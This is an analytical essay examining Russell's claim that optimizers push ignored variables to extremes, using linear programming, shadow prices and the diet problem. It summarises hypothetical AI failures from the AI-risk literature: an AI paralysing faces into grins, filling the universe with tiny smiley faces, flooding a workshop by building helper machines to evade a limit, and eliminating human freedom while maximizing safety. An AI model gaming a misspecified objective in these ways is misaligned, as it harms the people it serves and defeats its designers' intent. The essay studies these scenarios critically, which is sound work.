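# Corner solutions and the claim that optimizers push unconstrained variables to extremes

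## What does the claim say, and who has made it?

In mathematical optimization, a corner solution has at least one variable at the limit of its allowed range. Many writers on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) assume that powerful optimizers end up at such solutions, and that the variables at their limits will include things people care about but left out of the instructions. The best-known version comes from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of a standard AI textbook. In *Of myths and moonshine*, a comment on the website Edge.org, Russell (2014) wrote that a system whose objective depends on only some of the variables it can change "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". If people care about one of those variables, he added, they may strongly dislike the result. He compared this to the story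 of King Midas, whose wish was granted literally.

Suppose a student asks a planning app to lay out the day before an exam. The app predicts the mark from hours of study alone, at two points an hour, and looks for the plan with the highest predicted mark. It divides the 24 hours among study, sleep and exercise, with a minimum of six hours of sleep set by its designer. It chooses 18 hours of study, six of sleep and no exercise, for 36 points. The app has no rule against sleep or exercise, but each hour spent on either lowers the predicted mark by two points, so the search cuts both as far as the limits allow. In Russell's notation, there are n = 3 variables, and the objective depends on k = 1 of them.

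### The terms

Rockafellar (2007), in *Fundamentals of Optimization*, defines an optimization problem as maximizing or minimizing some function relative to some set, which often represents the choices open to someone. The function is called the objective, and in the student's case it is the predicted mark. The set is called the feasible set and contains every combination of values that the constraints allow. For the student, these are all the ways of dividing 24 hours that leave at least six for sleep.

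The mark is also a proxy objective, meaning one that stands in for what people want and captures only part of it. Neth gives everyday examples in *Against Proxy Optimization*. People care about education and measure test scores, care about health and count steps, and care about welfare and measure GDP. Sleep and exercise are ignored variables in the student's problem because they can change but do not appear in the objective.

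A constraint binds when the solution is exactly at its limit. In the student's plan, the 24-hour total, the six-hour minimum for sleep, and the zero-hour minimum for exercise all bind. A 20-hour daily limit on studying would not bind, because the plan has only 18 hours of study.

A corner solution can leave some variables between their limits. *Applied Optimization*, a set of lecture slides for engineers, has an example with three generators that must together produce 10 units of power. The first can produce 1 to 4 units, the second 2 to 5, and the third 3 to 6. Suppose (these costs are only for illustration) that each generator has a fixed cost per unit, and that the first is the cheapest and the third the most expensive. The cheapest plan is then a corner solution that runs the first generator at its maximum of 4, the third at its minimum of 3, and the second at 3, which is between its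 limits.

In an interior solution, the variable lies strictly between its limits. The student's plan would have one for sleep if the app's designer made the prediction more realistic, for example by having each hour of study earn a quarter of a point for every hour the student has slept. The old plan of 18 hours of study and six of sleep would then earn 27 points, while the best split, 12 hours of each, would earn 36. Sleep is no longer at its limit because the objective now depends on it. Exercise, which the objective still ignores, stays at zero.

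The two versions of the app also show the difference between linear and concave. The original prediction was linear: the eighteenth hour of study added two points, exactly as the first did. A concave objective has diminishing returns, so that each further unit adds no more than the one before. In the revised app, moving an eleventh hour from sleep to study gains three quarters of a point, moving a twelfth gains a quarter, and moving a thirteenth loses a quarter. (A linear objective just meets the definition of concave, since each unit adds the same amount as the last.)

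### Can, usually or must

Readers can interpret Russell's sentence in three different ways. The weakest interpretation is that ignored variables *can* end at extremes, and the student's plan is enough to establish this.

A stronger reading is that optimizers *usually* push unconstrained variables to extremes. To check this claim about a population of problems, one would have to say which problems belong to the population and how to count them. Russell's word, "often", falls between "can" and "usually", since something that happens a third of the time happens often.

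The strongest reading is that ignored variables *must* end at extremes. This is a universal claim, so a single counterexample disproves it. The student's app provides one if it also chooses the colour of the pen. The colour doesn't affect the prediction or use up study time, so every colour is equally good and nothing pushes the app's choice to an extreme.

How strong a version of the claim an argument about AI needs depends on its conclusion. A warning needs only the claim that optimizers *can* push unconstrained variables to extremes, plus some reason to think that the bad cases are not vanishingly rare. Russell aimed at little more than this in 2014. In the same comment, he wrote that he was not offering a proof of disaster and did not need one, because a convincing argument for a more than infinitesimal possibility would be enough. A forecast that AI with an imperfect objective will do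 great harm by default needs the claim that optimizers *usually* push the variables people care about to extremes.

### Two meanings of "unconstrained"

The word "unconstrained" in Russell's sentence is confusing because in the optimization literature it normally describes a variable without constraints, whereas Russell means a variable that the objective does not depend on.

In the textbook sense, the extreme can be growth without limit. GAMS's *Dealing with Models that are Unbounded* (2020), a guide from a maker of optimization software, gives the problem of maximizing 3X₁ − X₂ + X₃, where X₁ must equal X₂ and X₃ cannot exceed 20. Each unit of X₁ adds 3 to the objective and requires a unit of X₂, which subtracts 1, for a net gain of 2. Because X₁ and X₂ are in the objective and have no upper limit, both can grow forever, and the problem has no best solution. The guide suggests capping X₁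 at one billion. The modeller should then see absurdly large values for X₁ and X₂ and can work out what is missing from the model.

Sleep in the student's plan, by contrast, is absent from the objective but appears in two constraints. It went to its minimum because an hour of sleep uses up an hour that could go to study. The pen colour is absent from both the objective and every constraint that matters, so the optimizer has no reason to prefer any particular colour. Variables that the objective ignores and that are "unconstrained" in the textbook sense therefore have the least reason to become extreme. "Ignored variable" is the safer term for what Russell meant.

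### How the claim spread

The worry is older than Russell's comment. In 2001 the computer scientist Bill Hibbard suggested training a system to recognize human happiness from faces, voices and body language, and then building an AI to produce as much happiness as possible. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), replied that such an AI would fill the reachable universe with molecule-sized smiley faces. Hibbard later acknowledged the flaw.

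The philosopher Nick Bostrom called this kind of failure "perverse instantiation". His example in *Superintelligence* (2014) is an AI with the final goal of making people smile, which paralyses their facial muscles into permanent grins. EA Forum's *Perverse instantiation* defines the term as satisfying an AI's goals in ways contrary to the intentions of the people who programmed it. This definition depends only on intentions, not on extremes, and read strictly it might even cover a welcome method that the programmers had not thought of.

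Russell made his comment a few months after the book came out, in reply to *The Myth Of AI*, an essay in which the computer scientist Jaron Lanier (2014) argued that the fear of runaway machines was a religious idea expressed in technical terms. Edge dates the essay 14 November 2014 and lists Russell among the people who replied. At least one online archive of quotations gives Russell's reply the same date, which is probably a mistake. MIRI's blog post of 18 November, *Three misconceptions in Edge.org's conversation on "The Myth of AI"*, ends with an update reporting that Russell had joined the conversation, so his reply most likely went up after that day. Later authors reproduce the sentence identically, so its wording is not in doubt.

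Other organisations quickly took up Russell's comment. The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), which Bostrom founded at Oxford, presented it as a description of its own position. *Stuart Russell's description of AI risk* (AI Impacts, 2017) lists it among the arguments for AI risk. Both quote the passage in which Russell says the danger comes from a machine making high-quality decisions that serve a badly specified objective, whether or not the machine is conscious.

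The connection to linear programming (the study of problems whose objective and constraints are all linear) dates from the year after the comment, when Soares (2015) published *The Value Learning Problem*, a MIRI technical report. Soares starts from Hibbard's proposal and imagines every possible outcome as a point in a space with three axes: the number of human-shaped objects that appear happy, their average size, and their average moral worth. Most of human history occupies a small region of this space, where the objects are people about two metres tall. The highest counts lie where the objects are tiny, and the smallest things that can mimic happiness have little moral worth. Soares then cites the theorem that a linear program reaches its maximum at a vertex, a corner of the feasible set, and adds that "for intuitively similar reasons" the best solution to a goal tends to lie on a vertex,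 an edge or a "hyperface" of the space of possibilities. He quotes Russell's sentence in support.

This analogy is loose. A hyperface is a whole flat side of the feasible set. A point on one side of a cube has one coordinate at its limit, while the other two can take any value within the cube. So being on the hyperface of maximum count fixes the count but does not by itself determine size or moral worth. The objects in Soares's example are small because of a separate fact about the world, that smaller objects take less material, so more of them can be made. The example is persuasive because that fact is plausible, and the theorem adds little.

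Soares also gives one example from a real system. In 2002 Bird and Layzell used an evolutionary algorithm to design an oscillating circuit. The algorithm instead turned tracks on the circuit board into a makeshift radio, which picked up and amplified signals from nearby machines. The researchers had not thought of the tracks as relevant, so this is good evidence that an optimizer will exploit variables its designers overlooked. It is weaker evidence for Russell's sentence, since nothing in the account suggests that those variables were pushed to an extreme.

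Yudkowsky turned the idea into an explicit two-part hypothesis in *Edge instantiation*, a wiki page last edited in March 2016. The first part is that, for most objectives people might write down or teach, the highest-scoring solution will lie at an edge of the solution space that looks weird to a human. The second is that most simple patches will fail because the next-best solution will lie at another weird edge. Yudkowsky classes the problem as a special case of Bostrom's perverse instantiation and distinguishes it from ambiguity. If "smile" were only ambiguous, an AI might pick an odd kind of smile by bad luck, whereas under edge instantiation it would pick odd smiles systematically because they score higher.

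Yudkowsky uses the sorcerer's apprentice to illustrate how a patch fails. Someone wants a cauldron filled, which takes four buckets, but writes an objective that increases with the amount of water, and the machine floods the workshop. The owner then forbids it to move more than 50 kilograms of material, so the machine uses its 50 kilograms to build other machines, which flood the workshop. Yudkowsky argues that even a goal with a definite finishing point leaves room for extreme strategies. He thinks a builder needs an objective that includes everything people care about, a system that optimizes only to a limited degree, a system that avoids large effects on the world, or some other solution that nobody has yet found.

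Yudkowsky credits Russell on the page but makes the claim stronger. Russell wrote that a system will often push the remaining variables to extremes, while Yudkowsky has him observing that this tends to happen to *all* unconstrained aspects of a solution. Elsewhere on the page, Yudkowsky describes the unconstrained variables as the ones left over when only some are "constrained or maximized". Read strictly, that describes variables like the pen colour. But in his examples, such as human freedom shrinking to zero as an AI maximizes human safety, more of one thing plausibly means less of another.

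Yudkowsky's cases are all thought experiments, and he calls the proposal a hypothesis. He assumes that an optimizer has no built-in tendency to do what people meant, and that human values are too complicated to write out in full. He expects the problem to be much milder in weak systems than in advanced ones. That may well be right, but it makes the hypothesis hard to test, because a weak system that behaves normally is not evidence against it.

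Yudkowsky and Soares make the most confident statement of the claim in the online supplement to their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In a section titled *If current AIs are mostly weird in extreme cases, what's the problem?*, they argue that misbehaviour confined to unusual situations is no comfort, since a superintelligent AI would be in unusual situations all the time. They add that the best solution to a problem tends to occur at the extremes. In a footnote, they quote Russell's sentence and write that the fundamental theorem of linear programming makes the result "certain" for a linear objective over a convex polygonal region. They say something similar tends to hold more widely, because many problems resemble that one.

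Over eleven years, Russell's "often" became "all" in one paraphrase and, for linear problems, "certain" in another. The theorem guarantees that if a best solution exists, there is one at a corner. But the second generator has a moderate value in a corner solution, which is a reason to check what that guarantee covers. The people who strengthened the claim were close colleagues, and the later texts make the claim more strongly without adding new cases from real systems.

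### Who doubts it

Most of the sceptics in the Edge conversation doubted the danger of AI in general and did not address Russell's sentence. Lanier thought the harm would come from devices such as armed drones, whoever or whatever controlled them. The psychologist Steven Pinker asked why an intelligent machine would want to take over the world. The physicist Lee Smolin complained that he could find no argument beyond an extrapolation of Moore's law, and the writer Kevin Kelly knew of no decision by an AI that its creators had regretted. Russell's sentence is a fairly direct reply to Pinker, because an optimizer can do harm without wanting power, as the student's app does when it cuts sleep to the minimum.

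Akin's eighth law of spacecraft design, an engineering maxim, contradicts the claim. It holds that in nature the optimum is almost always "in the middle somewhere", and that one should distrust anybody who places it at an extreme. Cook, in *Akin's eighth law of spacecraft design says*, contrasts this with linear programming, where the best point is always at a corner, and notes that nature is not linear, though it is often approximately linear over some useful range.

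The remaining doubts are more specific. Armstrong's *When Goodharting is optimal* (2019) argues that some results that look like failures caused by a proxy are the best available, and that people fear them because they left something they know about their own values out of the objective. Deep learning raises another difficulty, since training optimizes an enormous number of parameters and most never reach extreme values. Neth treats the harm as conditional, asking when maximizing a proxy makes people worse off.

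## Why does a linear program have a best solution at a corner?

The theorem that Soares and Yudkowsky cite applies to linear programs. In a linear program, the objective is a weighted sum of the variables, such as two points for each hour of study plus one for each hour of sleep, and each constraint limits some other weighted sum. The points that satisfy all the constraints form a flat-sided shape called a polyhedron. With two variables, it is a polygon that may extend to infinity on one side. A vertex, or corner, is a point of the shape that does not lie between two other points of the shape.

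*The Geometry of Linear Programming* (Hough, 2023) states the fundamental theorem of linear programming, which is that if a linear program's feasible set has at least one vertex, then either the objective can improve without limit or some vertex is a best solution.

Suppose P is a best solution but not a vertex. Then P lies between two other feasible points, Y and Z, say a third of the way from Y to Z. Because the objective is linear, P's score is two thirds of Y's score plus one third of Z's. Neither Y nor Z can score more than P, since P is a best solution. If either scored less, this weighted average would be less than P's score. So Y and Z score the same as P, and so does every feasible point on the line through them.

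*Solutions of Linear Programs*, a set of university lecture notes, finishes the argument by sliding along that line. All the variables in its version must be zero or more, so in at least one direction the slide must stop when a variable that was above zero reaches zero. The variables that were already at zero stay there. If the stopping point isn't a vertex, the same argument applies again. Each slide leaves fewer variables above zero, so the process ends after a finite number of slides at a vertex that scores as well as P. P is still a best solution too, because the vertex only ties with it.

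### A baker with four hours and six packets of butter

Suppose a baker makes x trays of bread and y trays of cake, and can make fractions of a tray. Each tray takes an hour in the oven, which is available for four hours, so x + y can be at most 4. A tray of bread takes one packet of butter and a tray of cake takes three, and there are six packets, so x + 3y can be at most 6. Neither x nor y can be negative. The feasible set has four vertices, and we can easily compute the score of each under three different objectives.

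| Vertex (bread, cake) | Bread alone: x | Sales, with cake at twice the price: x + 2y | Total trays: x + y |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (4, 0) | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| (3, 1) | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| (0, 2) | 0 | 4 | 2 |

If the baker only wants bread, the best plan is four trays of bread and no cake. Cake, the ignored variable, ends at its lower limit, which fits Russell's sentence.

If cake sells for twice as much as bread, the best plan is three trays of bread and one of cake. Bread can range from 0 to 4 trays and cake from 0 to 2, so neither is at the end of its range. The plan is at a vertex because it uses all the oven space and all the butter, so the baker can't make more of one product without making less of the other. A vertex therefore need not be a corner solution, where some variable is at the end of its range. This plan stays best as long as a tray of cake sells for between one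 and three times as much as a tray of bread. If cake sells for less than bread, the baker should make only bread, and if it sells for more than three times as much, only cake. A small error in a price can therefore change the whole plan when the ratio is close to one or three.

If the baker maximizes total trays, (4, 0) and (3, 1) are both optimal with 4 trays, and so is every plan on the edge between them, such as three and a half trays of bread and half a tray of cake. The theorem still holds because two of the best plans are vertices, though infinitely many others are not. The plan a computer returns depends on the algorithm.

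### Why most variables are zero at a vertex

Only a limited number of variables can be above zero at a vertex, and this is the part of the theory that most resembles Russell's claim. We can see the limit by adding a variable for the unused part of each resource, which turns each constraint into an equation. The baker's problem then has two equations, x + y + s = 4 and x + 3y + t = 6, where s is the spare oven time and t the spare butter. All four variables are zero or more.

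At each vertex, exactly two of the four variables are above zero. The plan (3, 1) makes both bread and cake and has no spare oven time or butter. The plan (4, 0) makes only bread, uses all the oven time and leaves two packets of butter. The plan (3.5, 0.5), in the middle of the tied edge, has three variables above zero because it makes both bread and cake and leaves one packet of butter.

According to Hough, if a linear program has n variables and m independent equations, n independent constraints must bind at a vertex. The equations supply m of them, and the other n − m must come from variables equal to zero, so at most m variables can be above zero. If more than m were above zero, there would be more adjustable quantities than equations. One could then shift those quantities slightly in some direction, or by the same amount in the opposite direction, without breaking any equation. The original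 point would lie between the two shifted points, so it wouldn't be a vertex.

Spare oven time and spare butter count as variables, so the number of different products the baker makes at a vertex can't exceed the number of resources that run out. With 50 products and the same two resources, there would still be a best plan that includes at most two products.

### The diet problem

The best-known example of this limit is in Stigler (1945), *The Cost of Subsistence*, which sought the lowest cost of an adequate diet. Stigler considered 77 foods and nine nutritional requirements: calories, protein, calcium, iron and five vitamins. He had no general method, so he discarded foods that gave poor value and found a good combination of the rest by trial and error. His answer was a year's supply of wheat flour, evaporated milk, cabbage, spinach and dried navy beans for $39.93 in 1939 prices.

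*The Diet Problem* (Dantzig, 1990) describes how George Dantzig tested the simplex method, which he had just invented. The algorithm solves a linear program by moving from vertex to vertex. In the autumn of 1947, Jack Laderman of the US National Bureau of Standards gave Stigler's data to nine clerks with desk calculators. After about 120 days of labour in total, they found the cheapest diet, which cost $39.69, 24 cents less than Stigler's.

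With nine requirements, a vertex can contain at most nine foods, so at least 68 of the 77 had to be absent. The cheapest diet has five: wheat flour, cabbage, spinach, beef liver and dried navy beans. Smith (1961), in *The Diet Problem Revisited*, points out the limit of nine but lists ten foods in the diet found by the simplex method, which can't be right.

Neither the cost nor the nine requirements accounted for palatability, and the result was a diet that Stigler said nobody recommended to anyone. Dantzig recalls that a government nutritionist became cold when he raised the subject. Stigler had noted in a footnote that official low-cost diets cost twice as much as his, for reasons he said were best known to the officials. Part of the extra money presumably paid for meals people would eat.

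The cheapest diet was bland because flour and beans happen to be cheap sources of nutrients. Nothing in the problem pushed palatability to its lowest possible value. Finding the least palatable adequate diet would be a different linear program with a different answer. If the cheapest sources of nutrients had been delicious, the same method would have produced a delicious diet.

### Dantzig's own diet

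Dantzig's second attempt went further wrong. In the early 1950s, while he was working at the RAND Corporation, his doctor told him to lose weight. He decided to let a computer choose his food, with a limit of 1,500 calories a day. This time he ignored cost and set out to maximize the feeling of being full, so that he would not be hungry. His proxy for fullness was the weight of the food minus the weight of the water in it, and he fed data on more than 500 foods into RAND's IBM 701.

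The first menu was odd but possible, apart from 500 gallons of vinegar. Dantzig's data listed vinegar as containing no water, so all of it counted towards feeling full. He removed vinegar from the list, and the next menu included 200 bouillon cubes a day. He tried four in a cup of hot water for breakfast and had to spit it out. When he asked his doctor why the nutritional requirements set no limit on salt, the doctor replied that most people had enough sense not to eat too much of it.

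Dantzig capped the cubes at three a day, which he says was how upper bounds on variables in linear programming began. The next menu had two pounds of bran. He capped bran as well, and the following day two pounds of blackstrap molasses replaced it, apparently because the two have similar nutrients. His wife, Anne, had been cooking from these menus. She then put him on a diet of her own that borrowed some ideas from the computer's, and he lost 22 pounds.

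The vinegar came from a wrong number in the data, which fits Cook's suggestion that when a model puts the optimum at an extreme, something unrealistic in the model may have pushed it there. The bouillon came from an omission. Salt was in neither the objective nor the constraints, and it rose to a dangerous level because a bouillon cube offered a lot of dry weight for few calories. The doctor's answer explains the omission. The people who wrote the requirements had no reason to rule out 200 cubes, because their readers would never consider eating that many.

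The series of fixes looks much like the pattern in Yudkowsky's hypothesis of edge instantiation, in which each patch leads to another strange solution. The case is real, though Dantzig told the story almost 40 years later and may have embellished it. But the solutions became less strange with each fix. Two pounds of molasses is a much smaller error than 500 gallons of vinegar, and by then Anne thought the menus contained good ideas.

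Other researchers have tried to bring palatability into the problem. Smith minimized calories subject to eight requirements, after discarding foods he judged unpalatable. His answer was about 14 ounces of haddock, 40 lettuce leaves, 1.4 cups of cooked turnip tops and almost half a cup of wheat germ, for 349 calories a day. He suggested that the dieter then add other foods, up to a chosen number of calories. Foytik, an agricultural economist at the University of California, Davis, found that nutritional minimums alone gave a diet of six or seven foods that many American families would reject, and added constraints to represent palatability. *The Cost of Decent Subsistence* (1979) instead makes food preference the objective and treats the budget and the nutrients as constraints. Preference depends on how often a person eats each food, so the objective is non-linear and the theorem does not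 apply.

### Where the theorem stops

Of the cases the theorem's conditions exclude, unlimited improvement is the easiest to encounter in practice. Smith notes that his problem would have no finite solution if it maximized calories instead of minimizing them, because its constraints set only minimums. The feasible set has vertices, but none of them would be best.

A feasible set can also have no vertex. Suppose x and y can be any numbers, including negative ones, and the only constraint is x + y ≤ 4. Then x + y reaches its maximum of 4 at every point on the line x + y = 4, but the feasible set is a half-plane, which has no corners. Hough gives the general condition that a polyhedron has a vertex exactly when it doesn't contain a whole line, endless in both directions. Quantities such as trays of bread or pounds of flour can't be negative, which rules this case out, so it rarely matters in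 practice.

When the feasible set is curved, an extreme point need not put every variable at an end of its range. Suppose x and y can be anywhere in a disc of radius 1 centred on zero, so that each can range from −1 to 1. Every point on the rim is an extreme point, because none lies between two other points of the disc. A linear objective still has its best solution at one of them. But maximizing x alone gives x = 1 and y = 0, so y, which isn't in the objective, is in the middle of its range.

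The theorem also fails when the objective is strictly concave, so that returns always diminish. Suppose the baker's prices fall as the shop fills up, so that x trays of bread bring in x(4 − x) and y trays of cake bring in y(2 − y). The plans (4, 0) and (0, 2) both earn nothing. The plan halfway between them, two trays of bread and one of cake, earns 5, which is the most the baker can earn. It leaves an hour of oven time and a packet of butter unused, so no constraint binds. The proof's averaging step no longer works, because a plan between two others can now earn more than either of them. If the baker counts only the money from bread, every plan with two trays of bread and at most one and a third trays of cake is equally good, and no other plan is better.

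The corner result also holds with increasing returns. *Solutions of Linear Programs* extends it to the maximum of any convex function, one for which a point between two others never scores more than the average of their scores, weighted toward the nearer one. A linear objective is the borderline case, where the score equals that average. Whether an objective is linear can also depend on how the problem is written. Rockafellar, for example, turns a seller's worst-case profit, which is not linear, into a linear objective by adding one variable.

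### Is Russell's claim "certain" for linear problems?

According to a footnote in the online supplement to If Anyone Builds It, Russell's claim is certain for a linear objective over a convex polygonal region. Requiring a polygon rules out two of the exceptions, since a polygon is bounded and has vertices. But the theorem doesn't imply that ignored variables end up at extremes.

One problem is that solutions can tie, so a best solution need not be at a corner. Gurobi's *Instability and the Geometry of Optimization Problems*, a guide from a maker of optimization software, gives the example of maximizing y over a square in which x and y each run from 0 to 1. The best value of y is 1, and x can be anything in its range. The solutions with x at 0 or 1 are corners, but x = 0.5 is just as good. The guide describes the idea that a problem has just one solution as a common misconception among beginners.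 It explains that in many practical problems, a handful of variables dominate the objective and the rest are there to make the plan workable. The cost of staffing, for instance, typically depends on how many people work on a given day and not on which ones. Russell also describes an objective that depends on a few of many variables, so ties are especially likely in the cases his sentence is about.

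The claim can fail even when there is only one best solution. Suppose the baker has plenty of butter but sells to a single café, which will take at most two more trays of bread than of cake. The oven is still free for four hours, each tray takes an hour, and the baker wants to make as much bread as possible. Without cake, the baker can sell only two trays of bread. Each tray of cake allows one more tray of bread but uses an hour of oven time, so the only best plan is three trays of bread and one of cake. Cake is absent from the objective and could range from 0 to 4 trays, yet it ends at 1. So even in a linear program over a polygon, a variable missing from the objective is not certain to end at an extreme.

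Unless the objective has the same value everywhere, every best solution to a linear program lies on the boundary of the feasible set, though not necessarily at a corner. From any point strictly inside, a small step in some direction would improve the score. At least one constraint therefore binds, but it may not involve the ignored variables. On Gurobi's square, the limit on y binds, and x can take any value within the square.

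The supplement may mean only that the whole solution lies at a vertex, since the passage above the footnote is about best solutions in general. That is true if there is exactly one best solution. But a vertex is an extreme combination of values, and each value in it may be moderate, as with the single tray of cake. Knowing that the solution is at a vertex therefore doesn't tell someone whether an AI will drive a particular thing they care about to zero.

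The limit on non-zero variables supports Russell's claim better than the theorem does. When a problem has many variables and few constraints, most variables must be zero at any vertex, whether or not the objective depends on them. This fits Russell's word "often". But the limit is looser when there are more constraints, and real problems can have many.

The supplement extends the claim to problems that resemble linear ones, but one of Gurobi's experiments shows that resemblance isn't enough for the claim to hold. The experiment maximizes randomly chosen linear objectives over a polygon with about a million sides, which is very nearly a disc. In the sample results, the solver's answer was never more than about two millionths away from the best point on a true circle. Each of these problems is a linear program, and the polygon's vertices are corners in the same sense as the baker's four trays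 of bread. But maximizing x over this polygon leaves y within a few millionths of zero, the middle of its range.

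## Why would an optimizer change a variable its objective ignores?

The first version of the planning app cut sleep to the minimum even though its objective ignored sleep. This is a counterexample to a natural objection to Russell's claim, that an optimizer has no reason to push a variable to an extreme if its objective ignores that variable, because it gains nothing from the change. The objection does hold for the colour of the student's pen.

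Sleep isn't in the objective, but it affects the highest predicted mark because it takes time from study. If the student sleeps eight hours instead of six, that mark falls from 36 points to 32.

You can predict where an optimizer will leave any ignored variable by fixing that variable at several values in turn and finding the best score the other variables can reach each time. If the best score keeps rising as the variable falls, the variable will end at its lower limit. If the best score peaks somewhere in the middle, the variable will end there. If the best score never changes, every value is equally good. An ignored variable can affect the score only by changing which values the other variables can take, so where it ends up depends on the constraints.

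### Shadow prices

Solving the problem again for every value of every variable would be slow. It is quicker to calculate the shadow price of each limited resource, which is how much the objective would gain from one more unit of it. If the day had 25 hours, the student would study for one more hour and the predicted mark would rise by two points, so an hour has a shadow price of two points. A 20-hour daily limit on studying would not bind, so its shadow price would be zero.

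The shadow price is exact only for small changes. *Convex Optimization*, a set of lecture slides by Boyd, Vandenberghe and Nobel, shows that in a convex problem (roughly, one with no increasing returns, in which any point between two feasible points is also feasible), each extra unit of a resource adds at most the shadow price, and each lost unit takes away at least that much. If the baker whose prices fall as the shop fills up has the oven for only two hours, the best plan is one and a half trays of bread and half a tray of cake, which earns 4.5, and an hour of oven time has a shadow price of 1. A third hour would add only 0.5, while losing an hour would reduce earnings by 1.5.

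According to *The Precise Management Meaning of a Shadow Price*, a short journal note, a shadow price already takes account of any costs that the objective subtracts, so the common description of it as the most one should pay for another unit of the resource can lead to wrong decisions. If the baker counts earnings after paying the usual price for butter, and another packet has a shadow price of 50 cents, it is worth paying up to 50 cents more than the usual price for that packet.

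### The first-order conditions

The Karush-Kuhn-Tucker conditions connect shadow prices to the best plan. They are also called first-order conditions because they involve only rates of change. Kuhn and Tucker published them in 1951, but Karush had already stated them in an unpublished master's thesis in 1939 (Farina, 2025, *Lagrange multipliers and KKT conditions*). Rockafellar notes that Lagrange had treated only constraints that are equations. Limits that a plan may or may not reach, like the 20 hours of study, need the later theory.

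Suppose an optimizer maximizes f by choosing variables v₁ to vₙ, each of which may have a lower and an upper limit. Let gᵢ be the amount of resource i that the plan uses and bᵢ the amount available, so that gᵢ ≤ bᵢ. Each resource has a shadow price λᵢ, which is never negative. The conditions begin with a rule for resources:

λᵢ(bᵢ − gᵢ) = 0

So a resource with some left over has a shadow price of zero, and a resource with a positive shadow price has none left over. The rule for variables uses the net gain from a small increase in vⱼ, per unit of increase:

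net gain = ∂f/∂vⱼ − Σᵢ λᵢ ∂gᵢ/∂vⱼ

The net gain from increasing a variable is what the increase adds to the objective directly, minus the value of the resources it uses up. At the best plan, the net gain is zero for a variable between its limits, zero or negative for a variable at its lower limit, and zero or positive for a variable at its upper limit. If a variable below its upper limit had a positive net gain, raising it would improve the objective, so the plan would not be the best.

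For an ignored variable, the first term is zero, so only the cost of the resources remains. There are three possible outcomes:

- The variable goes to its lower limit if increasing it always uses up a resource with a positive shadow price. If increasing it always frees such a resource, it goes to its upper limit.
- The variable takes an interior value if a moderate level leaves the most room for the objective. At that level, a small increase uses up as much value as it frees, so the net gain is zero.
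- The variable is undetermined if it touches no binding constraint. Its net gain is zero at every value, so the conditions don't favour any of them.

### One problem with all three outcomes

Suppose a factory has a budget of 10 and maximizes its output, x, where each unit costs 1. It can also spend an amount y on a park for the neighbours. Its machine runs at speed z, and any speed other than 3 wastes (z − 3)² of the budget. The factory's paint can be any shade w from 0 (white) to 1 (black), at no cost. The problem is to maximize x subject to

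x + y + (z − 3)² ≤ 10, y ≥ 0, 0 ≤ w ≤ 1.

The only resource is the budget, and λ is its shadow price.

| Variable | Net gain from a small increase | What the conditions require | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output, x | 1 − λ | Zero, since x has no limit of its own, so λ = 1 | 10 |
| Park, y | 0 − λ = −1 | Negative, so y is at its lower limit | 0 |
| Speed, z | 0 − 2λ(z − 3) | Zero, since z has no limit of its own | 3 |
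| Paint, w | 0 | Nothing | Anything from 0 to 1 |

Because λ is positive, the factory spends its whole budget, and setting y = 0 and z = 3 leaves 10 for output. The objective ignores the park, the speed and the paint, but each has a different outcome.

Farina proves that in a convex problem, a plan that meets the conditions is optimal, provided that some plan satisfies the constraints with room to spare. The factory's problem meets these requirements. For example, spending 1 on the park and nothing on output, at speed 3, leaves 9 of the budget unspent. One can also confirm the answer without the theory, because the budget limits x to at most 10 − y − (z − 3)².

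The same formula gives the output lost by protecting an ignored variable. Requiring the factory to spend 2 on the park would reduce output to 8. Requiring a speed of 5, perhaps because the machine is quieter then, would reduce output to 6. But small changes in speed reduce output very little. Raising z from 3 to 3.1 reduces it by 0.01 units, while raising y from 0 to 0.1 reduces it by 0.1. A rule about the paint would not reduce output at all.

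The park gets nothing only because the budget is scarce. Suppose the factory's customers will buy at most 6 units. The best output is then 6, at least 4 of the budget is left over, and λ is zero. The factory could spend anything from 0 to 4 on the park without reducing output. So anyone arguing that an AI will eliminate something people care about needs to show that the AI is short of a resource that thing uses.

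### Where the conditions mislead

In a problem that isn't convex, the conditions can hold at a bad plan. Suppose any speed other than 3 saves the factory money, so that the constraint is x + y − (z − 3)² ≤ 10, and that the speed can be anything from 0 to 5. A speed of 3 still meets the conditions, with an output of 10, because the marginal net gain from changing the speed is zero there. But 3 is the worst speed, and stopping the machine (z = 0) raises output to 19.

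The conditions can also fail at the best plan. Farina's example amounts to maximizing x where x and y can't be negative and y can be at most (1 − x)³. The best plan is x = 1 and y = 0. The ignored variable, y, is at its lower limit, as expected, because a larger y leaves less room for x. But no shadow price satisfies the conditions, because the gain in x per unit of loosening the limit on y grows without bound as the loosening gets smaller. Loosening the limit by a thousandth would let x rise by a tenth, and loosening it by a millionth would let x rise by a hundredth. The test of fixing y and finding the best score still works here.

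### Moderate values serve the objective

In an example from Rockafellar, a teenager with limited money plans to sell sun hats and umbrellas at the Olympic Games. The teenager can store some stock for free in a basement and rent more space from a neighbour. The model has no rule against renting useless space because, as Rockafellar explains, optimizing eliminates that waste. Optimization is useful partly because it cuts whatever uses up a scarce resource without helping the objective, which in the student's app included sleep.

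A simpler version shows how an ignored variable can end at a moderate value. Suppose the teenager sells only hats and wants to stock as many as possible with $100. A hat costs $4 and takes up half a cubic metre. The basement holds 5 cubic metres, and the neighbour offers up to 20 more cubic metres for $2 each.

The best plan is to buy 22 hats and rent 6 cubic metres. Renting less would leave too little room for 22 hats, and renting more would use money that could buy hats. An extra dollar would allow 0.2 more hats, and an extra cubic metre of free space would allow 0.4 more. Renting a cubic metre costs two dollars, worth 0.4 hats, and provides space also worth 0.4 hats, so the net gain is zero.

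Six cubic metres is the best amount for stocking hats. The neighbour may have hoped to rent out all 20, or may want to keep the room empty, but neither wish affects the plan. Similarly, a planner that maximizes a factory's output would give the workers as much rest as makes them most productive, which might be seven hours a night and no holidays. It would do this only while the factory needed the workers. If machines could do the work for less, the workers' rest would use resources without raising output, so the planner would give them as little as the constraints allow.

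### Yudkowsky's smiling faces

In Yudkowsky's best-known example, an AI maximizes the number of smiling faces and makes them as small as possible. If the AI can use a total volume V of material and each face has volume s, it can make N = V/s faces. The goal ignores size, but larger faces use up material that could make more faces. Increasing s changes the number of faces at a rate of −λN, where λ is the number of extra faces that one more unit of material would allow. This rate is negative at every size, so the AI chooses the smallest size it can.

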